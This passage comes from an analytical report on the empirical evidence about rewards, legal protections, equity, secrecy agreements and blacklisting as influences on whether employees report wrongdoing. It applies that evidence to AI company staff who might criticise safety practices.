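A $5 reward increased reporting about threefold or more in three of the four comparisons. Faces lowered reporting by 16 percentage points when the public was unaware of its loss and raised it by 16 points when the public was aware, averaged over sessions with and without rewards and adjusted for other differences. Butler and colleagues infer that employees expected strangers to see them as disloyal in the first case and as public-spirited in the second.

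The groups were small, so individual figures in the table can be misleading. The 9%, for example, is two people out of 22, and its difference from 19% could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear why the reward had no effect when the public knew about its own loss but could not send faces. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may have displaced a moral motive, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

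A hurried safety test resembles the hidden harm in this experiment because members of the public won't know they were put at risk. But an employee who goes to the press can explain the risk, which may turn expected disapproval into approval. Disapproval from colleagues could be harder to change, and Butler and colleagues deliberately left it out to keep the experiment simple.

### When payment reduces reporting

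Fiorin (2022), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, worked with Afghanistan's Ministry of Education to survey 2,040 employees of 151 schools by phone. Surveyors promised confidentiality, read out the names of ten colleagues and asked whether each had been at work every day of the previous week. They offered some employees phone credit worth about $1.30, or two hours' pay, for each colleague they reported absent. They also told some employees that the ministry might see the names of colleagues reported absent and penalise them, and assured the others that it would not.

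When penalties seemed possible, 15.2% of unpaid employees reported at least one recent absence. Payment lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points, or almost a third. When the reports could do no harm, 6.4% of unpaid employees reported an absence, and payment raised that share by 5.7 points, nearly doubling it.

The sum was the same in both cases, so it can't have been too small to motivate anyone. Employees also seem to have wanted their reports to have consequences, because unpaid employees reported more often when penalties were possible. Fiorin concludes that many objected to taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 41.7% of school employees thought unpaid reporting was wrong, but 69% had reservations about paid reporting. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where a majority opposed it.

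Paid reports were no less accurate than unpaid ones. Employees whom auditors had found absent on unannounced visits were three times as likely as others to be named. Despite the promise of confidentiality, 75.3% of participants thought they might face problems for reporting an absence, and they were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than those who expected no trouble. Fiorin did not randomize this fear, so people who expected trouble may have differed in other ways. Fear doesn't explain why payment backfired, though, because payment had similar effects on people who feared retaliation and people who didn't.

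Perhaps the American students responded to rewards so differently because they were reporting a stranger who would lose $7, whereas the Afghan employees were naming people they worked with, whose jobs might be at risk. An AI researcher who reports a careless colleague is closer to the Afghan employees' position, at least on a small team. Complaining about a chief executive's decision may feel less like a betrayal. Fiorin's result does not show that a very large reward would fail, since nobody in the experiment could earn more than about $13.

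A reward programme may make people less likely to report problems too small to qualify than if there were no programme. ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment in which Berger, Perreault and Wainberg gave 166 graduate accounting students descriptions of a fraud. The students thought a report was more likely if the whistleblower would receive a reward, but less likely if the fraud was too small to qualify for one. An AI company that paid only for reports of major hazards might similarly discourage reports of minor ones, which often lead investigators to major ones.

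Money may also change how people think about the decision to report. In research described by NC State (2015), people who had already been offered money became more willing to report a fraud when the offer rose, but people who had at first been offered nothing did not. Taylor, one of the researchers, thought the first offer had made reporting an economic choice instead of an altruistic one, and advised companies to focus on trusted protection against retaliation.

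A company could avoid some of these problems by giving the reward money to someone else. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these "prosocial" rewards increased people's willingness to report no less than cash did, even though the whistleblower is personally worse off than with cash. They found only weak evidence that such rewards work by making the report seem more moral.

Rewards probably won't help much if employees expect punishment. In *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, money increased people's trust in the organisation, which in turn increased their intention to report, only when the threat of retaliation was low. When the threat was high, money had no significant effect on trust, and people with strong inner motives for reporting trusted the organisation less than people who responded to outside rewards. If AI employees are similar, a company that threatens its critics and then sets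 up a hotline that pays for reports may put off the conscientious staff it most needs to hear from.

### Groups that choose their members

A critic's next job depends on whether other people want to work with them. Reuben and Stephenson (2013), in *Nobody likes a rat*, studied this by letting participants report group members who lied for personal gain. Reporting brought a penalty on the whole group, including the reporter, but when membership was fixed, enough people reported to make lying unprofitable.

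Then Reuben and Stephenson let groups choose their members. The groups generally shunned people who had reported lies, even groups in which nobody lied. Shunning reporters made it easier for groups to form in which lying was common.

The honest groups' behaviour is the most troubling part for a potential critic. It suggests that a group with nothing to hide may still avoid a known reporter, perhaps because its members fear a mistaken accusation or simply dislike informers. Some careful AI companies would probably welcome a researcher who exposed a careless one. But if others avoid such researchers, *r*, the share of forfeited equity that a new employer would replace, could be low for critics even without blacklists or bad references from former managers.

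However, a laboratory group has much less reason than an AI company to overlook a reporter's reputation. The participants could easily choose someone else, whereas a company may badly want a researcher with rare skills. The experiment also involved people who reported their peers for lying, so its results may overstate how much groups would avoid someone who had criticised a company's policy.

### Protection and false reports

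Legal protection should make reporting less risky, but it can also attract reports from people who want protection for other reasons. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this with 600 students at the University of Hamburg in *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017). In each of 30 rounds, an employer could gain 50 points by harming a third party. An employee, who knew whether the employer had done so, could send a report to a prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points. Three rounds counted for payment, at 15 points to the euro, so a dismissal cost at most €2.67.

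Half of the employees were productive and half unproductive. An employer made 10 points more by keeping a productive employee than by hiring a replacement, but 40 points less by keeping an unproductive one. Without protection, employers dismissed 1% of productive employees who had stayed silent and 30% of productive employees who had reported. Many employers therefore gave up money to dismiss a whistleblower, even though the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so they gained no lasting reputation for toughness.

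Mechtenberg and colleagues then tried three rules that prevented dismissal. Under the first, any report protected the employee. The second also required the prosecutor to open an investigation, and the third required the investigation to confirm the wrongdoing. In the table, a report is true if the employer had caused harm and false if the employer had not.

| Protection | True reports, unproductive / productive employees | False reports, unproductive / productive employees |
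|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% |
| After any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% |
| After an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% |
| After confirmed wrongdoing | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% |

Easy protection greatly increased honest reporting, but it increased false reporting even more. Unproductive employees had a motive to report falsely, since employers dismissed nearly all of them if they could. Productive employees were very unlikely to be dismissed if they kept quiet, yet ten of the 44 who could send false reports under the easy rule did so at every opportunity. Those ten were more risk-averse, on average, than the 16 who never did, and may have wanted protection from even a small chance of dismissal.

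Prosecutors investigated 93% of reports when there was no protection, but only 65% when any report brought protection. Employers' misconduct was no lower when any report brought protection than when there was none, but it was lower when protection depended on confirmed wrongdoing.

For an outsider, easy protection makes a complaint weaker evidence of wrongdoing and silence stronger evidence that there was none. Suppose the chance that an employer has misbehaved is 50%. At the rates in the table, a report from a productive employee raises that chance to 82% without protection, but only to 70% under the easy rule. Silence lowers it to 30% without protection and to 15% under the easy rule. Under the strict rule, both are strong evidence, with the chance rising to 94% after a report and falling to 17% after silence.

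*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), a substantial revision of the same paper, replaced the term "fraudulent claims" with "non-meritorious claims". The change matters for AI safety because an evaluator who warns that a model might help with a cyberattack can be honest and careful but still wrong. In the laboratory, the employee always knew the truth, so anyone who sent a false report did so knowingly.

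The strict rule also worked well partly because investigations revealed the truth. In another treatment, where investigations sometimes reached the wrong answer, false reports were still much rarer than under the easy rule, at 22% for unproductive employees and 17% for productive ones. But investigators may be unable to settle a dispute about the risk of a rare disaster. Even if they could confirm whether the hazard existed, an evaluator who correctly judged that there was a 30% chance of a serious hazard would go unprotected seven times out of ten.

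## Statistical studies of share options, secrecy agreements and rewards

Unlike the experiments, company records cover people who risked their jobs and savings. Because these records lack random assignment, the more convincing studies use an outside event, such as a new law or a court ruling, that changed what some employees, but not others, stood to gain or lose by speaking up. Economists have found such events for unemployment benefits, secrecy agreements and cash awards, but the main study of equity had no such event to use.

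### Options at companies accused of false accounting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, came closest to testing whether equity keeps employees silent. They collected 784 class-action lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, in which shareholders accused 663 US companies of false financial reporting. They measured the stock options each company granted to rank-and-file employees as a percentage of all its shares, and compared these grants with a control group's and with the same company's in other years. The averages below are from Posner's summary of the study on the law blog Cooley PubCo.

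| Companies and period | Options granted to rank-and-file staff, as % of shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of misreporting to its discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

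The accused companies granted about half as much again as the control companies while the alleged misreporting lasted. Among the accused, companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, at 6.14% of shares compared with 3.47%. (The overall average of 2.49% is higher than both averages in the last two rows, so the whistleblower comparison must use a different period or set of cases.)

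Options give employees a strong interest in keeping a fraud hidden because an option's value falls faster than the share price. An employee with an option to buy a share at $20 gains $10 by using it when the share trades at $30. If news of a fraud cuts the share price by 30%, to $21, that gain falls by 90%, to $1.

The sums per person were probably modest, though. At a company worth $1 billion with 2,000 employees, the difference between 1.37% and 2.44% is options on about $5,350 of shares per employee, and an option is worth less than a share. By comparison, OpenAI's equity pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee. In Friebel and Guriev's model, the chief executive also pays the manager who can prove the fraud, whereas a grant to the whole workforce goes mostly to people who know nothing about it. The averages don't show whether the few who did know received more.

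Sloan (2016), discussing the paper in the same issue of the journal, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues had also described the evidence as circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees kept quiet. Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, nevertheless presented the wish to discourage reporting as an established reason for the grants in its press release.

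The difference in averages could have several other explanations. The accused companies were already granting 2.17% before the alleged misreporting began. If the control companies' grants were steady at 1.62%, nearly two-thirds of the gap existed before there was any alleged misreporting to hide. Fast-growing companies that are short of cash often pay in options, and their shares are prone to the sudden falls that lead shareholders to sue.

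The rise from 2.17% to 2.49% is harder to dismiss because it took place within the accused companies. But false accounts inflate the share price, and overpriced shares are a cheap way to pay people, so a finance director might have increased the grants for that reason alone. One would expect the later drop to 1.67% if the companies no longer needed to buy employees' silence, but also if they were in disgrace and had stopped hiring. Many US companies also cut back on options in the mid-2000s, when a new accounting rule made them deduct the cost from their profits.

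Company size could account for some of the difference between accused companies with and without a whistleblower. Large companies tend to grant a smaller percentage of their shares, and they have more employees who might report them. Researchers can adjust for size, but not easily for how well the executives hid the fraud. The sample is also small. Only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower, according to Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, so the 1.37% average is based on perhaps 70 companies.

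Morris also points out that the study includes only companies that got caught. If options are very good at keeping employees quiet, the companies that used them most successfully are missing from the study, and the true effect could be larger than the estimate. But shareholders sometimes sue after a fall in the share price when nobody has committed fraud, and employees at those companies had nothing to report.

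A later study, *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022), examined how accounting employees' incentives related to the quality of their companies' financial reports. These employees are the staff most likely to notice false accounts. The relationships between incentives and reporting quality were stronger at companies where senior executives' contracts gave them more to gain from misreporting. The effect of an employee's pay may therefore depend on what their superiors want, which a study of option grants alone would miss.

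Call and colleagues provide good evidence that large option grants were correlated with silence at companies accused of fraud, but much weaker evidence that the options caused the silence.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Dismissal costs an employee less when unemployment benefits are generous. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether large increases in these benefits led employees to file more safety complaints with the regulator. They counted the complaints at individual workplaces.

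Suppose a worker who earns $1,000 a week expects to be unemployed for 20 weeks if dismissed. If unemployment benefits rise from $400 to $500 a week, the expected loss of income falls from $12,000 to $10,000. The factory is as dangerous as before and the manager is as likely to retaliate, so a rise in complaints would suggest that fear of lost income had kept some workers quiet.

Complaints rose, and so did violations and penalties, which suggests that many of the additional complaints were justified. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effects mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This is good evidence that complaints rose because employees were less afraid of retaliation. If higher benefits had made everyone more inclined to complain, well-run firms should have seen a similar increase.

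An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. By this estimate, fear of dismissal holds back about 37 complaints for every 100 that employees file now, or 27% of the 137 they would otherwise file. But the estimate extrapolates from the effect of partial increases in benefits to the effect of removing the risk completely, which nobody has observed. It also leaves out milder punishments, such as a bad review.

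The main threat to the inference is that benefits may have risen alongside something else that affects complaints. For example, a state government that raises benefits might also be friendlier to unions, which help workers to complain. Higher benefits could also make workplaces more dangerous if people who are less afraid of dismissal take less care. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos checked whether the increases had caused more underlying misconduct and ruled this out. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) studied legal protection instead of benefits and reached a compatible result.

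An extra $100 a week would make little difference to the imaginary researcher with $12 million of unvested equity. It could matter more to the lower-paid contractors who label data or test AI models. The study still supports one part of the decision rule for speaking, because it shows that people complain more when more of what they would lose in a dismissal is replaced. A rival's offer to replace forfeited equity should also make people more willing to complain, although no one has measured that effect.

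### State laws that narrowed secrecy agreements

In a survey of 33,000 US workers, 57% had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and 88% of firms used such agreements for at least some staff. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines what happened when three states limited these agreements. It treats non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements together because employers often put both in the same contract.

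California's law, which took effect in January 2019, barred employers from making staff sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, either as a condition of employment or in return for a raise or bonus. It also covered agreements that employees had already signed. New Jersey followed in March 2019 with a law limited to discrimination, retaliation and harassment. An Illinois law of January 2020 covered unlawful employment practices more generally, but only in new contracts that the employer had imposed without bargaining. All three laws also prohibited retaliation, and none removed protection for trade secrets.

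Sockin and colleagues measured the effect in about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. California passed other workplace laws at the same time, so the researchers could not rely only on comparing ratings there before and after the law. They also compared industries in which secrecy agreements are more and less common. The agreements cover 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services but only 41% in construction. If they had been stopping workers from posting criticism, ratings should fall further in professional services than in construction once the law takes effect. Finally, the researchers subtracted the same difference between industries in states without such a law, in case professional services were getting worse everywhere.

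Their estimate implies that the laws lowered ratings in professional services by about 0.08 stars relative to construction. For an industry with average use of secrecy agreements, they estimate a fall of 0.16 stars, or 4.7%, relative to a hypothetical industry with no agreements. Since even construction had a rate of 41%, this second figure depends on the effect being linear outside the range of the data.

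The reviews also changed in ways that fit the explanation. The section on a workplace's drawbacks became 8% longer, while the section on its good points did not grow. Language about harassment and bullying became 22% more common, though it had appeared in only 1.9% of reviews. Reviewers became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of being identified. They had some reason to be afraid, since more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, though mostly without success. Workers' complaints to the federal agencies for equal employment and workplace safety seem to have increased as well.

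The published version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), reports slightly larger effects. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Most of the fall was at firms whose ratings were already low, as one would expect if secrecy agreements mainly protect bad employers.

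The laws only protected people who disclosed unlawful conduct, yet employees also gave lower ratings for career opportunities and senior management, which rarely involve breaking the law. Perhaps secrecy agreements had discouraged far more speech than the new laws protected, and employees who heard that the agreements had been weakened felt free to complain about other things too. If so, even a narrow legal change could have a wide effect on criticism. But the ratings could also have fallen because something other than the laws made employees in these industries and states unhappier.

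The laws followed the #MeToo movement, in which many women described sexual harassment at work. News coverage of secrecy agreements peaked around the time the laws passed, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to this publicity. The pandemic also began soon after the laws took effect, and restrictions in the three states may have affected some industries more than others. The comparison with other states accounts only for effects that an industry experienced nationwide. With three states and 15 industries, there are few independent cases, even though there are millions of reviews.

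Other researchers have looked for effects of such laws beyond Glassdoor reviews. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections in states that restricted the agreements. Inspections are a more demanding test than anonymous reviews because they can lead to fines. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found more news about the affected companies, especially on legal problems and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. The increase came mostly at companies with large workforces that already attracted press attention, so the laws may be less help to someone with a story about a small company.

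An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that after states limited the agreements, safety and other working conditions improved and employers filled vacancies faster. Conditions could have improved despite more complaints and lower ratings if employees first revealed old problems and employers then fixed them. Sockin and colleagues describe their own results as short-run effects, which fits that sequence. These studies all rely on the same small wave of state laws, so they support one another less than studies of separate laws would. Another change in those states that biased one study's results may have biased the others too.

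### Larger awards for reporting fraud

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government, on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied 5,138 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012.

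Dey and colleagues used three appeals-court rulings that made suing more profitable in some parts of the country. In 1994 the court for the western states limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined. In 2002 another appeals court allowed whistleblowers to recover more than they had claimed in their first complaint, and in 2007 a third upheld penalties far larger than the damage done. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its region, so the researchers could compare the change in lawsuits there with the change elsewhere. Appeals courts assign judges to cases at random, so the rulings are unlikely to have been a response to a local rise in fraud.

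Courts covered by a ruling received 6.9% more lawsuits. The average district court had fewer than three of these suits a year, so this is about one additional suit per court every four or five years. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer on its investigations. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If larger awards had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, these shares should have fallen.

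A whistleblower can sue in any district where the company does business, so some of the increase might have come from people who chose a more generous court for a suit they would have filed anyway. Dey and colleagues found no drop in lawsuits at the other courts, which makes this less likely. The Justice Department might also have changed its behaviour. After the 1994 ruling, for example, it had reason to join more cases to stop whistleblowers and companies from making deals at the government's expense. That would increase the share of cases it joined even if the whistleblowers' evidence was no better. To check this, Dey and colleagues looked at fraud suits the department had started itself and found much smaller effects. The number of lawsuits is still better evidence of what whistleblowers did than the length of the investigations, but it is incomplete because about 2,500 suits from the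 period remained secret under court seal.

Dey and colleagues found no sign that awards lead employees to go straight to the government before the company has a chance to fix the problem, as critics fear. Their estimate rules out a fall of more than 1.5 percentage points in the share of suits that began with an internal complaint. Of 1,666 employee whistleblowers, 897 first complained inside the company, usually to their supervisor or top management and very rarely through a hotline. Of those 897, 60% said the company ignored the complaint and 6% said it opened an investigation. These figures rely on the whistleblowers' own accounts, and they exclude cases in which the company listened and the employee had no reason to sue.

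In *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, Collier describes Zheng's argument that rewards above a certain size lead to less whistleblowing because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. Dey and colleagues measured whether employees told their superiors about fraud, so their results don't show whether superiors had started sharing less information with employees.

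Dey and colleagues calculate an expected award of about $140,000 by multiplying an 18.5% chance of settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a whistleblower's share of 20%. They estimate that this more than offset the average whistleblower's loss of later income. But more than four in five whistleblowers get no settlement, and those who succeed wait an average of four years for the money.

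In the earlier worked example, speaking cost an AI employee $65,000 if a rival would replace most of the unvested equity and $305,000 if nobody would. An expected award of $140,000 would cover only the first cost. Dey and colleagues similarly doubt that the awards are large enough to persuade senior managers to sue. Rank-and-file employees filed about 59% of the employee lawsuits and upper management only 4%, though companies have far fewer senior managers. Many AI researchers resemble senior managers in what they stand to lose.

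### Differences between accounting fraud and AI safety

Exposing accounting fraud lowers the share price almost by definition, because the fraud had inflated it. The University of Georgia's *Business study shows that when a whistle blows, stock market investors sound the alarm* describes research in which allegations of financial wrongdoing hurt a company's share price for at least two years. But an AI employee who reveals that a team cut a safety test short may not move the price, and some investors might welcome the news that a model will reach customers sooner.

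Call and colleagues attribute employees' silence mainly to the link between their options and the share price. Exposing a fraud that cuts the price by 30% would cost an employee with $5 million of vested shares $1.5 million, compared with $5,000 for the safety complaint in the earlier worked example. If the share price kept employees quiet at the accused companies, the finding about options is weak evidence about most safety disputes.

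Equity can also keep employees quiet because they fear forfeiting it, and this effect doesn't depend on how investors react. Call and colleagues' figures can't separate it from the effect of owning a stake in the share price, because a company that granted more options in a given year usually gave its employees both a larger stake and more to lose by leaving. If forfeiture explains most of their result, the result would apply much better to AI companies, whose far larger grants would probably make the effect stronger.

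The findings on complaints and lawsuits also depend on what the law covers. A False Claims Act suit requires a fraud against the government, and a workplace safety complaint requires a hazard to workers. The state secrecy laws protect people who disclose unlawful conduct. Testing an AI model only briefly may break no law, except perhaps a newer AI law, and employees who object to it would then have no award to claim. They might also doubt that a complaint would achieve anything. If so, reducing what they stand to lose by complaining would lead to fewer additional complaints than it did among factory workers, who could summon an inspector.

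Some safety complaints do involve ordinary lawbreaking. A company that used invented test results to sell a model to a government agency might face a False Claims Act suit, and one that lied to investors about a security breach could see its share price fall. The older studies apply much better to such cases.

The results on secrecy agreements probably apply most directly to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where the broadest of the three laws applies, and such agreements are common in the industries closest to theirs. The reviews also often described conduct that was lawful but unwelcome, as many safety complaints do. But the details of a safety complaint may identify its author, which is less of a risk for a Glassdoor reviewer describing a bad manager.

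## Blacklisting in other industries and the evidence for it in AI

Unemployment benefits and cash awards replace part of what a dismissed employee loses, but a similar job would replace more. If other employers refuse to hire known critics, a complaint can end someone's career. Such refusals are hard to prove, because employers can reject applicants without giving a reason, and applicants rarely learn what a former manager said about them. The clearest proof comes from the British construction industry, where investigators found a blacklist.

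### The Consulting Association's files on construction workers

After a national strike in the early 1970s, a group of large British construction companies began keeping shared records on workers they expected to cause trouble. The group operated inside the Economic League, which had collected information on left-wing activists since 1919. When the League closed in 1993, the companies moved the construction records to a new body, the Consulting Association. Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, ran the association until 2009.

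Kerr told a parliamentary inquiry how a check worked, according to the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013). A company that needed 20 workers might receive 50 applications and fax the names to Kerr, who compared them with his index. If none matched, he phoned the personnel department and said "All clear." If one did, he told the department only which name was the exception. He then phoned the company's "main contact", usually a senior personnel manager, and passed on what was on the worker's card. The clerks who handled applications never heard the details, and the lists of names were destroyed at the end of each working day.

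Member companies paid an annual subscription, initially £3,500, plus between £1 and £2.20 for each name they checked. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from invoices that it had checked about 66,000 names. It and its predecessors spent just over £200,000 between 1996 and 2009, or roughly £3 a name including the subscription. At that price, a company could routinely check everyone, even if it had no grudge against any of them.

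The same companies supplied the information. A manager reported a worker through the main contact, and Kerr's office recorded the allegation on a card, with a code number for the company that had made it. Some cards cite local officials of an electricians' union, whom the worker might have expected to be allies. The companies later admitted that no one had effectively verified the allegations. Workers could not correct their cards because they didn't know the cards existed.

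Extracts that the Scottish Affairs Committee published show that a worker could be given an entry just for raising a safety problem. One worker "showed signs of militancy over safety" after starting a job. Another "drew H&S issues to the attention of site manager", and a third had been elected safety representative. Ian Davidson, the committee's chairman, picked the extracts from the fifth or so of the material that he had time to read, so they don't show how common such entries were. The committee's explanation was that a dispute over safety could delay a project and trigger penalty clauses, so a worker could be expensive to employ even when he was right about a hazard.

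David Smith, an engineer and union safety representative, could not find work in construction after 2001 and later became a lecturer in health and safety law. He obtained his blacklist file in 2009 and sued Carillion, which had bought Mowlem, one of the companies that reported him. Carillion conceded that Mowlem had passed on information between 1997 and 1999 to penalise Smith for his union and safety work. It said it did so for pragmatic reasons, because it could no longer contest such old events, but the judges thought the evidence against Mowlem very powerful. Smith still lost in the Court of Appeal, in *Smith v Carillion (JM) Ltd & Anor* (2015), because the law at the time protected only employees and he had worked for Mowlem through an agency, with no contract with the company itself.

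Companies sometimes hired workers who had cards, as a few of the cards record. Kerr argued that he ran no blacklist because each company made its own decision, but the Scottish Affairs Committee dismissed this defence as "evasive wordplay". One card describes a man who had worked on a company's sites for six years through subcontractors. His project manager, who was also a friend, called him one of the best workers there. But he failed the check when he applied to the company directly, because the person deciding had only the card to go on.

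A newspaper article in June 2008 led the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, to the association's premises in Droitwich. Its officers raided the premises on 23 February 2009 and seized an index of about 3,200 names. They left behind at least 90% of the papers because their warrant covered only the construction blacklist, and the files on environmental activists were later destroyed. Kerr was fined £5,000, which the construction company Sir Robert McAlpine paid. The regulator ordered 14 companies to stop using the database but prosecuted none of them.

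Most of the people on the list didn't learn from the raid that they were on it. About 2,400 people phoned the regulator to ask whether they were listed, and by the time of the inquiry it had confirmed that 198 of them were, about 6% of the names on the list.

Eight companies set up their own compensation scheme in 2014, which had paid 308 people by October 2015, according to Designing Buildings' *Blacklisting case statement*. That month they admitted their part in the vetting but still disputed how much loss it had caused. They apologised in the High Court in May 2016. *Apology for blacklisted workers*, published by GMB, one of the trade unions that sued, reproduces the agreed court statement and puts the settlements at around £75 million for 771 claimants. That figure includes £25 million in legal costs, which leaves an average of about £65,000 each. The separate figures for unions and law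 firms in the campaign magazine Hazards add up to only £31 million for 695 people, or about £45,000 each, and either average is small for someone who spent years shut out of a trade.

### Whistleblowers' later careers

The construction files show one employer reporting a worker and others refusing to hire them. Statistics on whistleblowers mostly cover only what the first employer did. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 17 employee whistleblowers in a study of fraud at large US companies. According to the summary by Dey and colleagues, 82% of them were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered at the company they had exposed. That figure doesn't measure difficulty in getting hired within the same industry, which Butler and colleagues list among the consequences of whistleblowing.

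Dey and colleagues studied a larger group, the employees who brought the False Claims Act lawsuits in their sample. Of the 897 who first complained internally, 37% said their employer fired them and 7% said they resigned. Another 16% reported harassment, and about 20% reported no retaliation. These figures, too, come from the whistleblowers' own accounts.

To find out what happened next, Dey and colleagues looked up whistleblowers on a professional networking site and found 89 profiles.

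| | Next job | Latest job, about eight years after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Better or equivalent | 52% | 58% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| Not enough information | 16% | 15% |
| In a different industry | 35% | 42% |

The whistleblowers went an average of 1.1 years between jobs. About two-thirds apparently found their next job in the same industry, so most were not shut out of it entirely. The 35% who changed industry may include people who couldn't get hired in their old one, but Dey and colleagues point out that some of these moves could be ordinary turnover. Self-employment is just as ambiguous, since some people start businesses because they want to and others because nobody will hire them.

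Only six of the 89 were senior managers, the group most relevant to AI researchers. None of the six moved to a better or equivalent job. Two took worse jobs and three became self-employed, though on average they had no gap in employment. Six people are too few to support a conclusion about senior staff.

Dey and colleagues also compared 86 of the whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age who had held similar positions, using the median income of each person's neighbourhood as a stand-in for their own. By this measure, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower in the years after the lawsuit, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The true loss could be a good deal larger, because a whistleblower whose pay halved but who stayed in the same house would show no loss.

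Even an accurate measure of income would not isolate the effect of blacklisting, because people who lose a job for any reason often earn less afterwards, and the colleagues in the comparison had not necessarily lost theirs. It would be better to compare the whistleblowers with people the same company dismissed for other reasons. If the whistleblowers took longer to find work, other employers were probably avoiding them.

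The studies also miss many people who reported problems anonymously and kept their jobs, which makes whistleblowing look more damaging than it is on average. They leave out employees who kept quiet because they expected that speaking up would end their careers in the industry. If the people who did speak had unusually good prospects elsewhere, their careers understate the risk to everyone else. The networking profiles add another bias, because people whose careers have collapsed are probably less likely to update them.

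A gap of 1.1 years would also cost far more in AI. Someone earning $75,000 a year, roughly the average income in this study, would lose about $80,000. Someone receiving OpenAI's average equity pay for 2025 would lose $1.65 million in equity alone.

### Silicon Valley's agreements not to recruit

Technology companies have secretly coordinated their hiring before, though not to keep critics out. In the second half of the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar made agreements, mostly in pairs, not to approach one another's staff with job offers. Some of their most senior executives were involved. In 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to his counterpart at Google, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter.

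The US Justice Department sued the six companies in September 2010 and settled with them the same day, on condition that they stop. Employees then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 people. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled it in 2015 for $415 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

The agreements covered whole workforces, regardless of what any employee had said about the company. They made it harder for staff to leave and held down pay, though an Apple engineer could generally still apply to Google without being contacted first. These arrangements were therefore not blacklisting, but they show that executives at rival companies, including one that is now among the largest employers of AI researchers, were willing to restrict hiring by private agreement. They would also have made criticism riskier for everyone, because an employee with fewer outside offers has fewer options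 after a dismissal.

Some companies refused to join the no-poaching agreements. Palm's chief executive turned Jobs down in 2007 and told him that such an agreement was probably illegal. Facebook refused a similar request from Google and kept hiring Google's staff. An agreement to shut out critics would have the same weakness, since a critic needs only one company willing to hire them.

### Whether AI companies blacklist critics

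Nobody has shown that AI companies blacklist people who criticise their safety practice. As of early December 2026, no list of critics or agreement between companies to refuse them work appears to have become public. Nobody seems to have sued over such a refusal, and no named critic seems to have produced evidence of losing a job offer, a grant or a collaboration because one company warned another.

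This absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a blacklist can stay hidden for years. The Consulting Association operated for almost 16 years before the raid, and many workers suspected a blacklist long before they could prove it. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and most staff at the large AI companies joined in the last few years.

Blacklisting in AI would also leave less of a trail. Construction companies needed an index because thousands of workers moved from site to site and no manager could know them all. Leading AI companies recruit from a much smaller group, many of whom have already worked together. Jacob Coxon, for instance, worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). A manager can phone a friend to ask about an applicant, and a hesitant reply may be enough to end the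 application.

Suppose five companies could hire a critic, and each has a 30% chance of rejecting them because of something it has heard. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five rely on the same former manager's opinion, that chance could be as high as 30%. A critic therefore has more to fear from a few well-connected people than from general wariness. The Consulting Association was so effective because it gave more than 40 companies the same source.

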